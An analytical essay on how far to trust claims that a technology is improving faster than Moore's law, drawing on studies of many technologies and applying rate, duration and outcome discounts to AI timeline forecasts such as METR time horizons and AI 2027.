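The three claims that held had to last three, five and about eight years. For the eight failed claims that were not already false when made, the median was ten years. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which requires a claim based on a longer record to hold for longer. But forecasters face the same problem, because the longer a rate of improvement has to last, the more chances it has to end.

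Two of the three claims were also easy to satisfy, because they required only that the technology keep improving faster than Moore's law, even if it slowed down. NHGRI's claim about sequencing therefore held even though the halving time roughly tripled, from five months to 15.

Honeywell's claim was much more precise. Tony Uttley, who ran its quantum business, told Fortune (2020) that the company was "on a trajectory" to increase quantum volume tenfold every year for five years. The company could direct its engineers towards that number, which an outside forecaster can't do. Mollick describes how Moore's law also came true partly because companies turned its predictions into production goals. NIH's 2004 target for sequencing costs had a similar effect and was nearly met on time. But Intel also controlled its own engineering and missed its target by a wide margin.

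Steady sales, which paid for each new generation of chips, are another possible explanation. *Next Steps in Quantum Computing* (2019) foresaw no such "virtuous cycle" for quantum computers. But sales don't separate the claims in the table that held from those that didn't very well, because Honeywell's rate lasted without such a cycle and disk density stalled despite the disk industry's enormous sales. With only three successes, any of these patterns could be a coincidence.

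### Why some slowing is expected

People tend to propose a law after a run of unusually good results. Schoelkopf's law states that engineers can delay the loss of quantum information by a factor of ten every three years. According to *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), colleagues of the physicist Rob Schoelkopf based the law on his experimental breakthroughs, and people began to use it as a prediction only later. Neven's law started as an observation inside Google during a few months of rapid progress, according to Scientific American's *A New “Law” Suggests Quantum Supremacy Could Happen This Year*.

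If claims follow good runs, many rates will slow afterwards even if the underlying trends don't change. Suppose 20 technologies all have an underlying rate of one doubling every three years, which is slower than Moore's law. Progress is uneven, and the number of doublings per year averages 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a typical year, growth is therefore between 2% and 55%.

Averaging over four independent years halves the standard deviation, to 0.15. The highest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The fastest technology will therefore appear to have grown by

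0.33 + 1.87 × 0.15 = 0.61 doublings a year

or one doubling every 20 months. Two or three of the 20 will appear to beat Moore's law, although none really does. Over the next four years, the apparent leader can expect to double every 36 months, like all the others.

| Technologies | Length of record | Apparent doubling time of the fastest | Expected doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, all the same | 4 years | 20 months | 36 months |
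| 100, all the same | 4 years | 17 months | 36 months |
| 20, all the same | 10 years | 24 months | 36 months |
| 20, with real differences as large as the noise | 4 years | 16 months | 23 months |

A longer record reduces the problem because good and bad years average out. Real differences between technologies reduce it too. In the last row, the fastest technology slows down but still beats Moore's law.

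*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures, but still found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart.

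In the example with identical technologies and a four-year record, this effect makes the doubling time 1.8 times longer. The doubling time for annealer qubits became twice as long, and Jurvetson saw no particular reason for the change, so luck could plausibly explain most of that slowing. Luck is a weaker explanation for disk density, whose doubling time more than tripled after records of 15 and 50 years, or for the triple product, which stopped growing altogether. These comparisons depend on invented noise levels. Real progress also has good and bad spells that last several years, and longer spells would make the effect stronger.

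### Choosing the starting point and the comparison

Speakers can also choose which period to cite. ITER's *Fusion Energy* page says key measures of fusion performance have improved 10,000-fold over 60 years, which is a doubling every 4.5 years. Hoang and Jacquinot's doubling time of 1.8 years covered a period of about thirty years when progress was faster.

In *The Fusion Marathon*, Clay Dumas says that progress in fusion over "the last three to four decades" has been faster than Moore's law. In Wurzel and Hsu's data, the tokamak record has risen only 33-fold since 1978, which is five doublings in more than forty years, all before 1996.

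A law can also keep its name while its content changes. Rose's law began as a yearly doubling, but *Rose vs Moore* (O'Shea, 2021) gave the doubling time as two years and still described the law as close to, or already, outpacing Moore's. Sood and colleagues make a similar point about Moore's law itself, writing that without a fixed slope it is "susceptible to hindsight bias".

People have also applied Rose's law to machines it doesn't cover. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), which assesses threats to internet encryption, acknowledges that the law covers only annealers but still uses it as a "loose upper envelope" on the pace of progress.

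A claim can be selective in its comparison as well as its metric. Google estimated that its 2019 quantum calculation would take a conventional supercomputer more than 10,000 years, Fortune (2022) reported, while researchers at IBM, a competitor, put the figure at two and a half days. Sometimes one claim is used as evidence for another. In 2013, the physicist Jonathan Dowling predicted "super exponential growth" in quantum computing. Ornes, in *Quantum Computers Finally Beat Supercomputers in 2019*, declared the prediction right based on Neven's report about Google's own chips.

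Many of the people who made these claims had money at stake. Jurvetson had invested in D-Wave, UUNET sold network capacity, and Intel and Nvidia sell chips. Researchers who depend on public funding also stand to gain from optimism. A financial interest is a reason to check a figure, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the claim will hold. Honeywell kept its promise, while Stephens and colleagues, who were not selling sequencing machines, projected a rate that had already ended.

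### Bias in the list

The 19 claims are not a random sample, because anyone who compiles such a list starts with the cases they have heard of. Spectacular failures are easier to find because people write many postmortems of them, as they did for the fiber glut and the Fifth Generation project. People remember Coffman and Odlyzko's correct estimate of internet growth largely because it contradicted a famous wrong one, and they have probably forgotten many other correct claims.

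The effect on the count could be large. If a failed claim was twice as likely as a successful one to enter the list, the 3 successes and 11 failures would correspond to a true success rate of 35%, not 21%:

| How claims entered the list | Implied share of rates that last |
|---|---|
| Success and failure equally likely | 21% |
| Failures twice as likely | 35% |
| Failures three times as likely | 45% |
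| Successes twice as likely | 12% |

The last row is possible too, because many failures leave no record. John Doerr never named the start-up that had supposedly tripled battery life, so nobody can check that claim. Technologies with long published records, such as disk drives and DNA sequencing, mostly succeeded well enough that people kept measuring them. On balance, failures are probably overrepresented in a list of famous cases, but nobody has measured by how much.

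A fairer sample would start from a fixed archive, such as every issue of several newspapers and trade magazines from 1990 to 2010. Researchers would search it for comparisons with Moore's law, keep every claim that gave a metric and a rate, and draw 100 at random, with no more than one per technology. They would record the metric, the period and any promised outcome before looking up what happened. Claims with no later data would stay in the sample, and the researchers would report the success rate twice, once counting those claims as failures and once as successes. If 21 of 100 scorable claims lasted, the 95% interval would be 14% to 30%, compared with the current 8% to 48%.

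The researchers would also need a comparison group of technologies from the same years that nobody had compared with Moore's law. If those slowed down just as often, the slowing would reflect how technologies normally develop rather than how people choose their claims. Sood and colleagues' data are closer to such a group than the 19 claims are, because the team picked six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries, and followed 26 technologies competing in them, whether or not anyone had made a famous claim about their progress.

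## What studies of many technologies show

The 19 claims scored so far came from well-known cases, but several research teams have measured dozens or hundreds of technologies, whether or not anyone had made such claims about them. About one technology in nine improves faster than computer chips, and more than half of those are in computing and communications. Extrapolating a trend works fairly well on average, but a forecast from a few years of data has a very wide margin of error. Information technology improved at an accelerating rate for about a century, but important parts of it have since slowed.

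### One technology in nine

The widest survey, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), covers nearly the whole US patent system. It sorts about five million patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technology domains, each the overlap between a US patent class and an international one. Of these domains, 201 improved by more than 36.5% a year, the survey's figure for integrated circuits.

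| Group | Domains | Faster than chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications | 174 | 106 | 61% |
| Everything else | 1,583 | 95 | 6% |
| All domains | 1,757 | 201 | 11.4% |

The equation behind these estimates treats them as continuous rates. Read that way, 36.5% equals growth of 44% a year, or a doubling every 23 months, which is very close to Moore's law.

Most technologies improve much more slowly than Moore's law. More than 60% of the domains improve by less than 12.5% a year, and the slowest include candles, tool handles and clothes hangers. People don't claim that these technologies are beating Moore's law, so the overall 11.4% is too low a base rate for the technologies that do attract such claims. The 61% rate applies to AI software, and the 6% rate applies to batteries and fusion reactors.

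A technology can use computers and still fall outside the fast group. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, from the AI research nonprofit MIRI, quotes a book that calls almost every component of medicine an information technology, "and therefore on an exponential trajectory". In the patent survey, medical diagnostics improves at 23% a year and pharmaceuticals at 7%. Improvement at any constant percentage is exponential, but both rates are far below the rate for chips.

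Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation for these differences. In their model, a technology improves slowly if its parts interact strongly, because a change to one part forces changes to others. Machines that carry a lot of power have this problem, and their engineers also have to deal with side effects such as waste heat. Software designers, by contrast, can keep the parts of a program largely separate. The rate also depends on how strongly performance responds to a change in design. For instance, doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts costs by about 40%. The model can be used to predict roughly how fast a technology with no record will improve, but its predictions still need independent tests.

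### Estimating growth from patent citations

Researchers had good performance records for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh and colleagues estimated the rest from citations. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation paths that link earlier patents to later ones. To allow for age and field, they compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the citation network, then converted the result to a rank between 0 and 1. Fitting the 30 measured technologies gave

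K = c · e^(6.22X − 4.97)

where K is the rate of improvement, X is the average centrality of a domain's patents, and c corrects for fitting the equation in logarithms. An extra 0.1 of centrality multiplies the estimated rate by 1.86. In earlier work, a closely related measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates, so it explained about 64% of the variation.

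The estimates are weakest for the fastest technologies. Measured rates ran from 3.1% to 65% a year (Benson and Magee 2018, *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*), but the estimates go up to 228.8%, for software that manages computer networks. The 20 fastest domains all involve software and have estimates above 140%. No measurements confirm that the formula still works at such rates, and some of its results are hard to believe, such as 128.6% a year for the design of liquid-crystal displays. Even as an ordinary annual percentage, that would be a nearly 4,000-fold improvement in a decade.

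The count of 201 is more reliable than these extremes, because the 36.5% threshold is within the range of the measured technologies. But some domains near the threshold are probably on the wrong side of it. The estimate for batteries and fuel cells is 14% a year, close to the 15% growth in battery capacity per dollar. For magnetic storage, the estimate is 22%, about half the long-run average for hard disks. Both technologies were probably among the 30 used to fit the formula, so even the close match for batteries and fuel cells isn't an independent test.

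Records of actual costs show a similar share of fast-improving technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compiles cost histories for 66 technologies. Only five (8%) improved faster than Moore's law: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

The patent survey can't directly measure how fast a young technology is improving. It needs three years of citations after each patent, and it leaves out domains with fewer than 100 patents, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge may include important emerging technologies. It can only show the typical rate of improvement in the field a young technology belongs to.

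### Algorithms against hardware

In 2010 a council of scientists that advises the US president wrote that, in many areas, gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) points out that the council gave only one example, programs that solve systems of linear equations, and checks the claim on 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. A family contains all the methods for solving one problem exactly, such as sorting a list.

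Sherry and Thompson measured how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Suppose a new method takes n log₂ n steps instead of n². It is about 100 times faster for a list of 1,000 items, and about 33 million times faster for a list of a billion. Whether algorithms beat hardware therefore depends heavily on the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement a year |
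|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The council's claim held for many areas, but it would not have held for most algorithms. Nearly half the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone found a method whose number of steps grew much more slowly with problem size than the exponential growth of the method it replaced.

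Algorithms also improve in a few large jumps. After its first algorithm, the average family had only 1.44 improvements that changed how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A record of a few years is therefore likely to contain either one big jump or no progress, and neither gives a reliable rate to extrapolate. The study provides little direct evidence about AI, because it covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer, which most machine learning does not.

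### How wrong an extrapolation can be

Farmer and Lafond tested how well past trends predict future costs. They treat progress as a random walk around an exponential trend. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

where μ is the average yearly change and the shocks are random, with a standard deviation of σ. The shocks are permanent. After an unusually good year, the technology stays ahead of its old trend line, but it has no tendency to improve unusually fast the next year.

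A forecaster who has data on the last m yearly changes takes their average and extends it τ years into the future. Two errors add up. New shocks contribute a variance of σ²τ. The estimate of μ also has an error, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats that error every year, which contributes σ²τ²/m. The total is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast ten years ahead, this variance is 30σ² if m = 5 and 15σ² if m = 20, so four times as much data halves it. Even an infinitely long record would leave a variance of 10σ², because nobody can predict the new shocks.

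The faster a technology improves, the more volatile it tends to be. By Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology that improves at the pace of Moore's law has a σ of about 0.28. Its central forecast for ten years is a 32-fold improvement, with these ranges of one standard deviation either side:

| Yearly changes in the record | Error variance | Range for ten years | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
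| 5 | 30σ² | 7-fold to 151-fold | 3.6 to 1.4 years |
| 20 | 15σ² | 11-fold to 96-fold | 2.9 to 1.5 years |
| No limit | 10σ² | 13-fold to 78-fold | 2.7 to 1.6 years |

These ranges are too narrow for a young technology, because the forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same few years. That multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated σ², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of yearly changes. The factor is 1.1 for m = 20 but 2 for m = 5, and the formula doesn't work when m is 3 or less. Neven's law was based on three months of data, far below that minimum.

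Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies from various past dates, as if the later data were unknown. Each forecast used five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to be followed by similar ones, and the model fitted well once it allowed for this. Using longer records also reduced the errors about as much as it should if each technology's underlying rate of improvement were stable.

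In Farmer and Lafond's forecasts for 53 technologies, progress was slightly slower than predicted at long horizons, but up to 11 years ahead the difference was small enough to be chance. This record looks much better than that of the famous claims, only 3 of which lasted out of 14, but the two are not directly comparable. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from every possible year, while people make claims after growth has been impressive. Also, 39 of the 53 technologies were chemicals or metals, and only five improved faster than Moore's law.

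The test also left out 13 of the original 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to exclude. If costs for any of the 13 fell at first and then stopped falling, leaving them out made extrapolation look more reliable than it was.

The model's forecasts are very uncertain for a fast-improving technology such as DNA sequencing. From September 2001 to January 2012, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about 12,400-fold. The same decline over the next ten years and four months would have brought it to 62 cents in May 2022, but the actual cost was $525, about 850 times higher. With Farmer and Lafond's σ of 0.83 for sequencing, that miss is only about 1.8 standard deviations. A 95% range would have extended about 1,600-fold in each direction, which is too wide to be of much use for planning.

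Forecasters can also use an experience curve, which predicts costs from production instead of time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that experience curves and simple exponential trends over time predicted costs about equally well. The two methods are nearly impossible to tell apart because production had also been growing exponentially. A time trend that was accurate in the past is therefore a less reliable guide for a technology whose production is about to stop growing rapidly.

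### Growth that speeds up

The best general evidence for superexponential growth comes from *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). The paper covers information storage, transmission and computation, each measured by performance and by performance per dollar. Five of the six data series go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, the doubling time shortened, and a constant doubling time did not fit the data.

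The team could not determine what form the acceleration took. In one curve that fit the data, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year, so performance would reach infinity on a definite date. Since that is impossible, such growth has to end, and the estimated dates were too uncertain to be useful. A doubly exponential curve fit about as well, as did two ordinary exponentials with a break between them. Steve Jurvetson, who named Rose's law, warned the team that anyone who picks the segments of a trend in hindsight can tell almost any story. The team therefore chose the break statistically, but did not treat it as a real technological revolution.

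These series also follow a task through several technologies. The storage series, for example, moves from punch cards to magnetic tape, magnetic disks and optical disks. Acceleration over a century can come from replacing one technology with a faster-improving one, even if none accelerates by itself. Such acceleration is therefore weak evidence that one young technology will keep speeding up.

Before this pattern ended, the computer scientist Jim Gray observed in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), that the computing power a dollar buys seemed to be growing at an accelerating rate.

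| Period | Technology | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1960 | Machines without transistors | 7 years |
| 1955–1985 | Separate electronic components | 2.3 years |
| From 1985 | Chips with very many transistors | 1 year |

Gray's observation passes the first test, because the doubling time had shortened twice and the later statistical work supports it. The acceleration did not last. Epoch AI's doubling times for the performance per dollar of graphics processors are 2.1 to 2.5 years, more than twice as long as in Gray's last period. Gray used the price of a whole computer system, so the two measures differ, but the gap is large.

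Gray also expected "several more years" of yearly doubling. This prediction is too vague to score strictly, but it may well have come true, since smaller transistors kept getting faster until the mid-2000s. Gray was careful about the longer term, noting that people disagreed about whether the acceleration would continue, and did not predict any practical result by a specific date.

The slowdown was uneven. The blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* notes that gains had slowed for serial hardware, which does one step after another, but not for parallel hardware, which does many at once. AI has benefited from parallel hardware. Growth in disk storage density also slowed, to only about 10% a year after 2012. Nagy and colleagues had warned in 2011 that their curves might not predict the future.

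Ship size is an older example of a superexponential trend that ended. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the size of the British navy's largest warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

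The choice of metric can also create an accelerating trend, or at least make one easier to find. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, report superexponential progress in infantry weapons over 800 years, from bows to assault rifles. Projectile energy showed no regular trend, so the researchers multiplied together speed, range, mass and rate of fire, each raised to a power chosen to make the result follow a regular growth curve. Four of the five curves they tried were superexponential. They call the result a "figure of regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance. Promoters of a young technology with no settled metric have similar freedom, and far fewer data points to constrain them.

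### Sudden jumps

A rapid burst of progress may also be a single jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends. It measured each jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the previous rate, minus the years it actually took. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

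| Largest jump found | Trends | Share of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, and clearly off the past trend | 12 | 32% |

AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are rough upper limits for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author supposes that only a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

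Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. In AI, the study found no jump of even ten years in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012. The AlexNet result rests on only two years of earlier competition data, which is too short a record to establish a normal rate of progress.

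A jump is sometimes the start of a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new kind of superconductor raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate would have, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Someone who sees only the first measurement after such a jump can't tell whether growth will stay fast or return to its old rate.

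A young technology can also improve steadily for years before it causes a jump in an older metric. Airplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Long-range missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted that jump, though not from the record for carrying weapons across the Atlantic.

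## How to discount a claim of fast progress in an AI timeline

Nobody can directly measure progress towards AI as transformative as the industrial revolution, so forecasters choose something they can measure, such as training compute, revenue or METR's time horizon, and guess what level would be enough. The time left is then

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

A claimed growth rate sets the doubling time in this formula. If the true doubling time is twice as long as claimed, the wait is twice as long. Mistakes about the target usually matter less, because a target twice as high adds only one doubling time to the wait.

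The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Its later *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a simple example of this arithmetic. Leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue doubles every 5.9 months. After 12.3 doublings, at the end of 2031, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy. If revenue took twice as long to double, it would reach that level in about 2038.

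The worked example here uses METR's time horizon, which its November 2026 figure put at about 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The target of a working year, or 2,000 hours, is 5.6 doublings away, so without any discount AI reaches it in mid-2028. That horizon is only a stand-in for transformative AI, and forecasters disagree widely about the right one. For *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland put the horizon needed for a "superhuman coder" at ten years, while a co-author put it at six weeks. Their estimates are 6.3 doublings apart, or about two years at the current rate.

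A claim of fast progress needs separate discounts for the chance that the claimed rate is too high, the chance that the rate won't last, and the chance that reaching the target won't bring the expected result.

### Discounting the rate

Growth rates differ by multiples, so it makes sense to average them on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a reference class has a typical rate r, and the logarithms of its members' rates have a standard deviation, or spread, of s. The claimed rate c is a noisy measurement, with an error of n on the same scale. The best estimate is then

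ln(rate) = w · ln(c) + (1 − w) · ln(r), where w = s² / (s² + n²)

The claim gets more weight if the measurement is good, and less if the technologies in the class are much alike.

For technology in general, a typical rate of 10% a year and a spread of 0.94 fit the patent survey and cost records reasonably well. With these values, 59% of technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year and 8% improve faster than computer chips. The noise value is harder to choose because it has to cover lucky years and selective claims as well as measurement error. A value of 0.5 means the true rate is usually within a factor of about 1.6 of the measured one.

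With these figures, w is 0.78. A claimed doubling every year is a continuous growth rate of 69%. Averaging it with 10% gives 45%, or a doubling about every 1.5 years.

AI arguably belongs with computing technologies, which usually improve faster. In the patent survey, 61% of them improved faster than chips. That share fits a typical rate of 42% if the spread is 0.5, or 47% if the spread is 0.94. The table shows the discounted doubling time for three claims, all with noise of 0.5.

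| Reference class | Claim of 12 months | Claim of 7 months | Claim of 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies (10%, spread 0.94) | 18 months | 12 months | 7.2 months |
| Computing (42%, spread 0.5) | 15 months | 12 months | 8.4 months |
| Computing (47%, spread 0.94) | 13 months | 8.6 months | 5.1 months |

Switching the reference class to computing makes the discount smaller for a claimed yearly doubling, but can make it larger for a claimed doubling every 3.6 months. If computing technologies improve at similar rates, a rate that fast would be very rare among them, so the formula attributes more of it to error. For extreme claims, the spread of rates in the class matters as much as the typical rate, and the spread is harder to know.

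Six of the earlier cases allow a rough check, using the class of all technologies:

| Claim | Claimed doubling time | Discounted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic, 1998 | 12 months | 18 | 11–13 |
| Disk density, 2009 | 25 months | 32 | 88 |
| Sequencing cost, early 2012 | 5.2 months | 9.6 | 32 |
| Annealer qubits, 2012 | 12 months | 18 | 24 |
| Quantum volume, 2020 | 3.6 months | 7.2 | 3.5 |
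| AI time horizon, 2025 | 7 months | 12 | 3.8 |

The discount improved three of these forecasts and made the other three worse. Where it helped, it was still too small. The technologies either kept up their pace or slowed sharply, and an average falls between the two, so it makes sense to treat a slowdown as an event that may or may not happen.

### Discounting the duration

The simplest way to discount a claim of fast progress is to assume a fixed chance each year that the trend slows. Of the eight claims that were true when made and whose outcome is known, two held, and a typical claim had to last about ten years. A one-in-four chance of lasting ten years works out to a 13% chance of slowing each year.

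The age of the trend gives another estimate. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. In a common version of the rule, the chance that a trend *a* years old will last *t* more years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The faster growth in time horizons began in early 2024, about 2.75 years ago, so the rule gives a 27% chance that it ends within a year.

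The example uses 20%, which is between these figures, and assumes that a slowdown triples the doubling time. Tripling is moderate compared with the cases, since the doubling time for annealer qubits rose twofold and the halving time for sequencing costs rose sixfold.

This discount hardly changes the median date for a target that is close. If the trend continues, AI would need only 1.7 years to reach a time horizon of one working year, and the trend has a 69% chance of lasting that long. But the date by which the forecaster can be 90% confident that AI will have reached that horizon moves from mid-2028 to early 2031.

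### Discounting the outcome

A model with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks may still fail at a year-long project in a company. If benchmark horizons are g times longer than horizons in real work, the benchmark target has to be g times higher, which adds log₂ g doublings.

Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google gave a gap of at least 33-fold (five doublings), though it probably exaggerates the difference. The example uses an eightfold gap (three doublings), which adds about 11 months at the current rate. Assuming a fixed gap may be too optimistic, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark projections. If that continues, both the gap and the delay will grow.

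Together, the discounts give these dates for a working-year horizon:

| Discounts applied | Median date | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mid-2028 | – |
| Duration | Mid-2028 | Early 2031 |
| Duration and outcome | Mid-2029 | Late 2033 |
| Duration, outcome and rate, with noise of 0.2 | Late 2029 | Late 2034 |
| Duration, outcome and rate, with noise of 0.5 | Early 2036 | Mid-2041 |

The last two rows both use all technologies as the reference class and differ only in how accurately the forecaster thinks METR's trend measures the underlying rate. With noise of 0.5, the doubling time becomes 7.2 months and the target is 5.2 years away. A slowdown along the way is then more likely than not, which makes the median another four years later. This probably counts some of the slowing twice, because the lower starting rate already allows for part of it.

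### When each doubling is quicker than the last

Superexponential growth has the opposite effect. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes time T₀, all the later ones together take

T₀ × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 9T₀

Infinitely many doublings therefore take, in total, ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the time horizon would become infinite after three years, in November 2029.

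| Doublings | Growth | Time at a constant 3.6 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 18 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 36 months | 23 months |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 72 months | 32 months |
| Unlimited | – | Never | 36 months |

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before makes little difference to the forecast for a nearby target but largely determines the forecast for a distant one. Its effect also depends heavily on the percentage. At 10%, the curve reaches infinity after three years. At 5% it would take six years, and at 15% it would take two.

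Recent data don't show doublings getting faster. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen from 3.6 months in February 2026 to 2.7 by November, but it hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because each estimate averages growth over a period and so responds slowly to a change.

### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes a world in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and soon afterwards most other work. In the timeline model published alongside it, the forecasters gave about 40% probability each to exponential and superexponential growth in time horizons, as the physicist titotal explains in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The superexponential version started in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 10% less time than the one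 before, so the curve reached infinity after 45 months.

That date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. According to titotal, a Reddit user reset the horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most common arrival year for the superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure had no margin of error, even though few other numbers affected the result as much. In a graph published with the scenario, each doubling got 15% easier, and Lifland confirmed that the graph did not come from the model.

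The forecasters had four arguments for superexponential growth. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this would make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Another was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. A third was that progress had recently sped up, but this could also be a single change to a faster exponential rate.

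The most fundamental argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upward. The forecasters themselves were unsure of this argument. METR scores the share of tasks a model completes, not whether it does better than people. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, the horizon stays finite even for a model that outperforms everyone.

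titotal also fitted two superexponential curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, the fit can't settle which kind of curve is right.

Other commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. *The practical value of flawed models*, whose author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying the simulation, praised the critique. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the challenge but argued that titotal in several places demanded too close a match to past data. That argument is a fair defense of forecasting from limited evidence, but it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 5%.

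The scenario's date was never a plain central estimate. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model.

### How the authors revised their forecast

The group's December 2025 model kept superexponential growth as its central case but gave much later dates. With median settings, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. The new one gave December 2031. The group breaks down the five-year difference from the earlier date as follows:

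| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | About 1 year |

Some of the first item came from a programming error. Much of the rest came from assuming that software never gets harder to improve, so that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of progress forever.

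Kokotajlo also showed how much the forecast still depended on the shape of the curve. The forecast was for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Switching to a purely exponential trend, with the other settings unchanged, delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. Keeping the exponential trend but using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030. At that faster rate, the trend reached the target before superexponential growth could make much difference.

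Forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in time horizons and added two measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the settings for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

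These forecasters also discount claims. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, doubling every 3.6 months, but they assumed it would grow five- to sevenfold a year, doubling every 4.3 to 5.2 months. By mid-2026, they judged that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At 75% of the predicted pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### Reasons for a smaller discount

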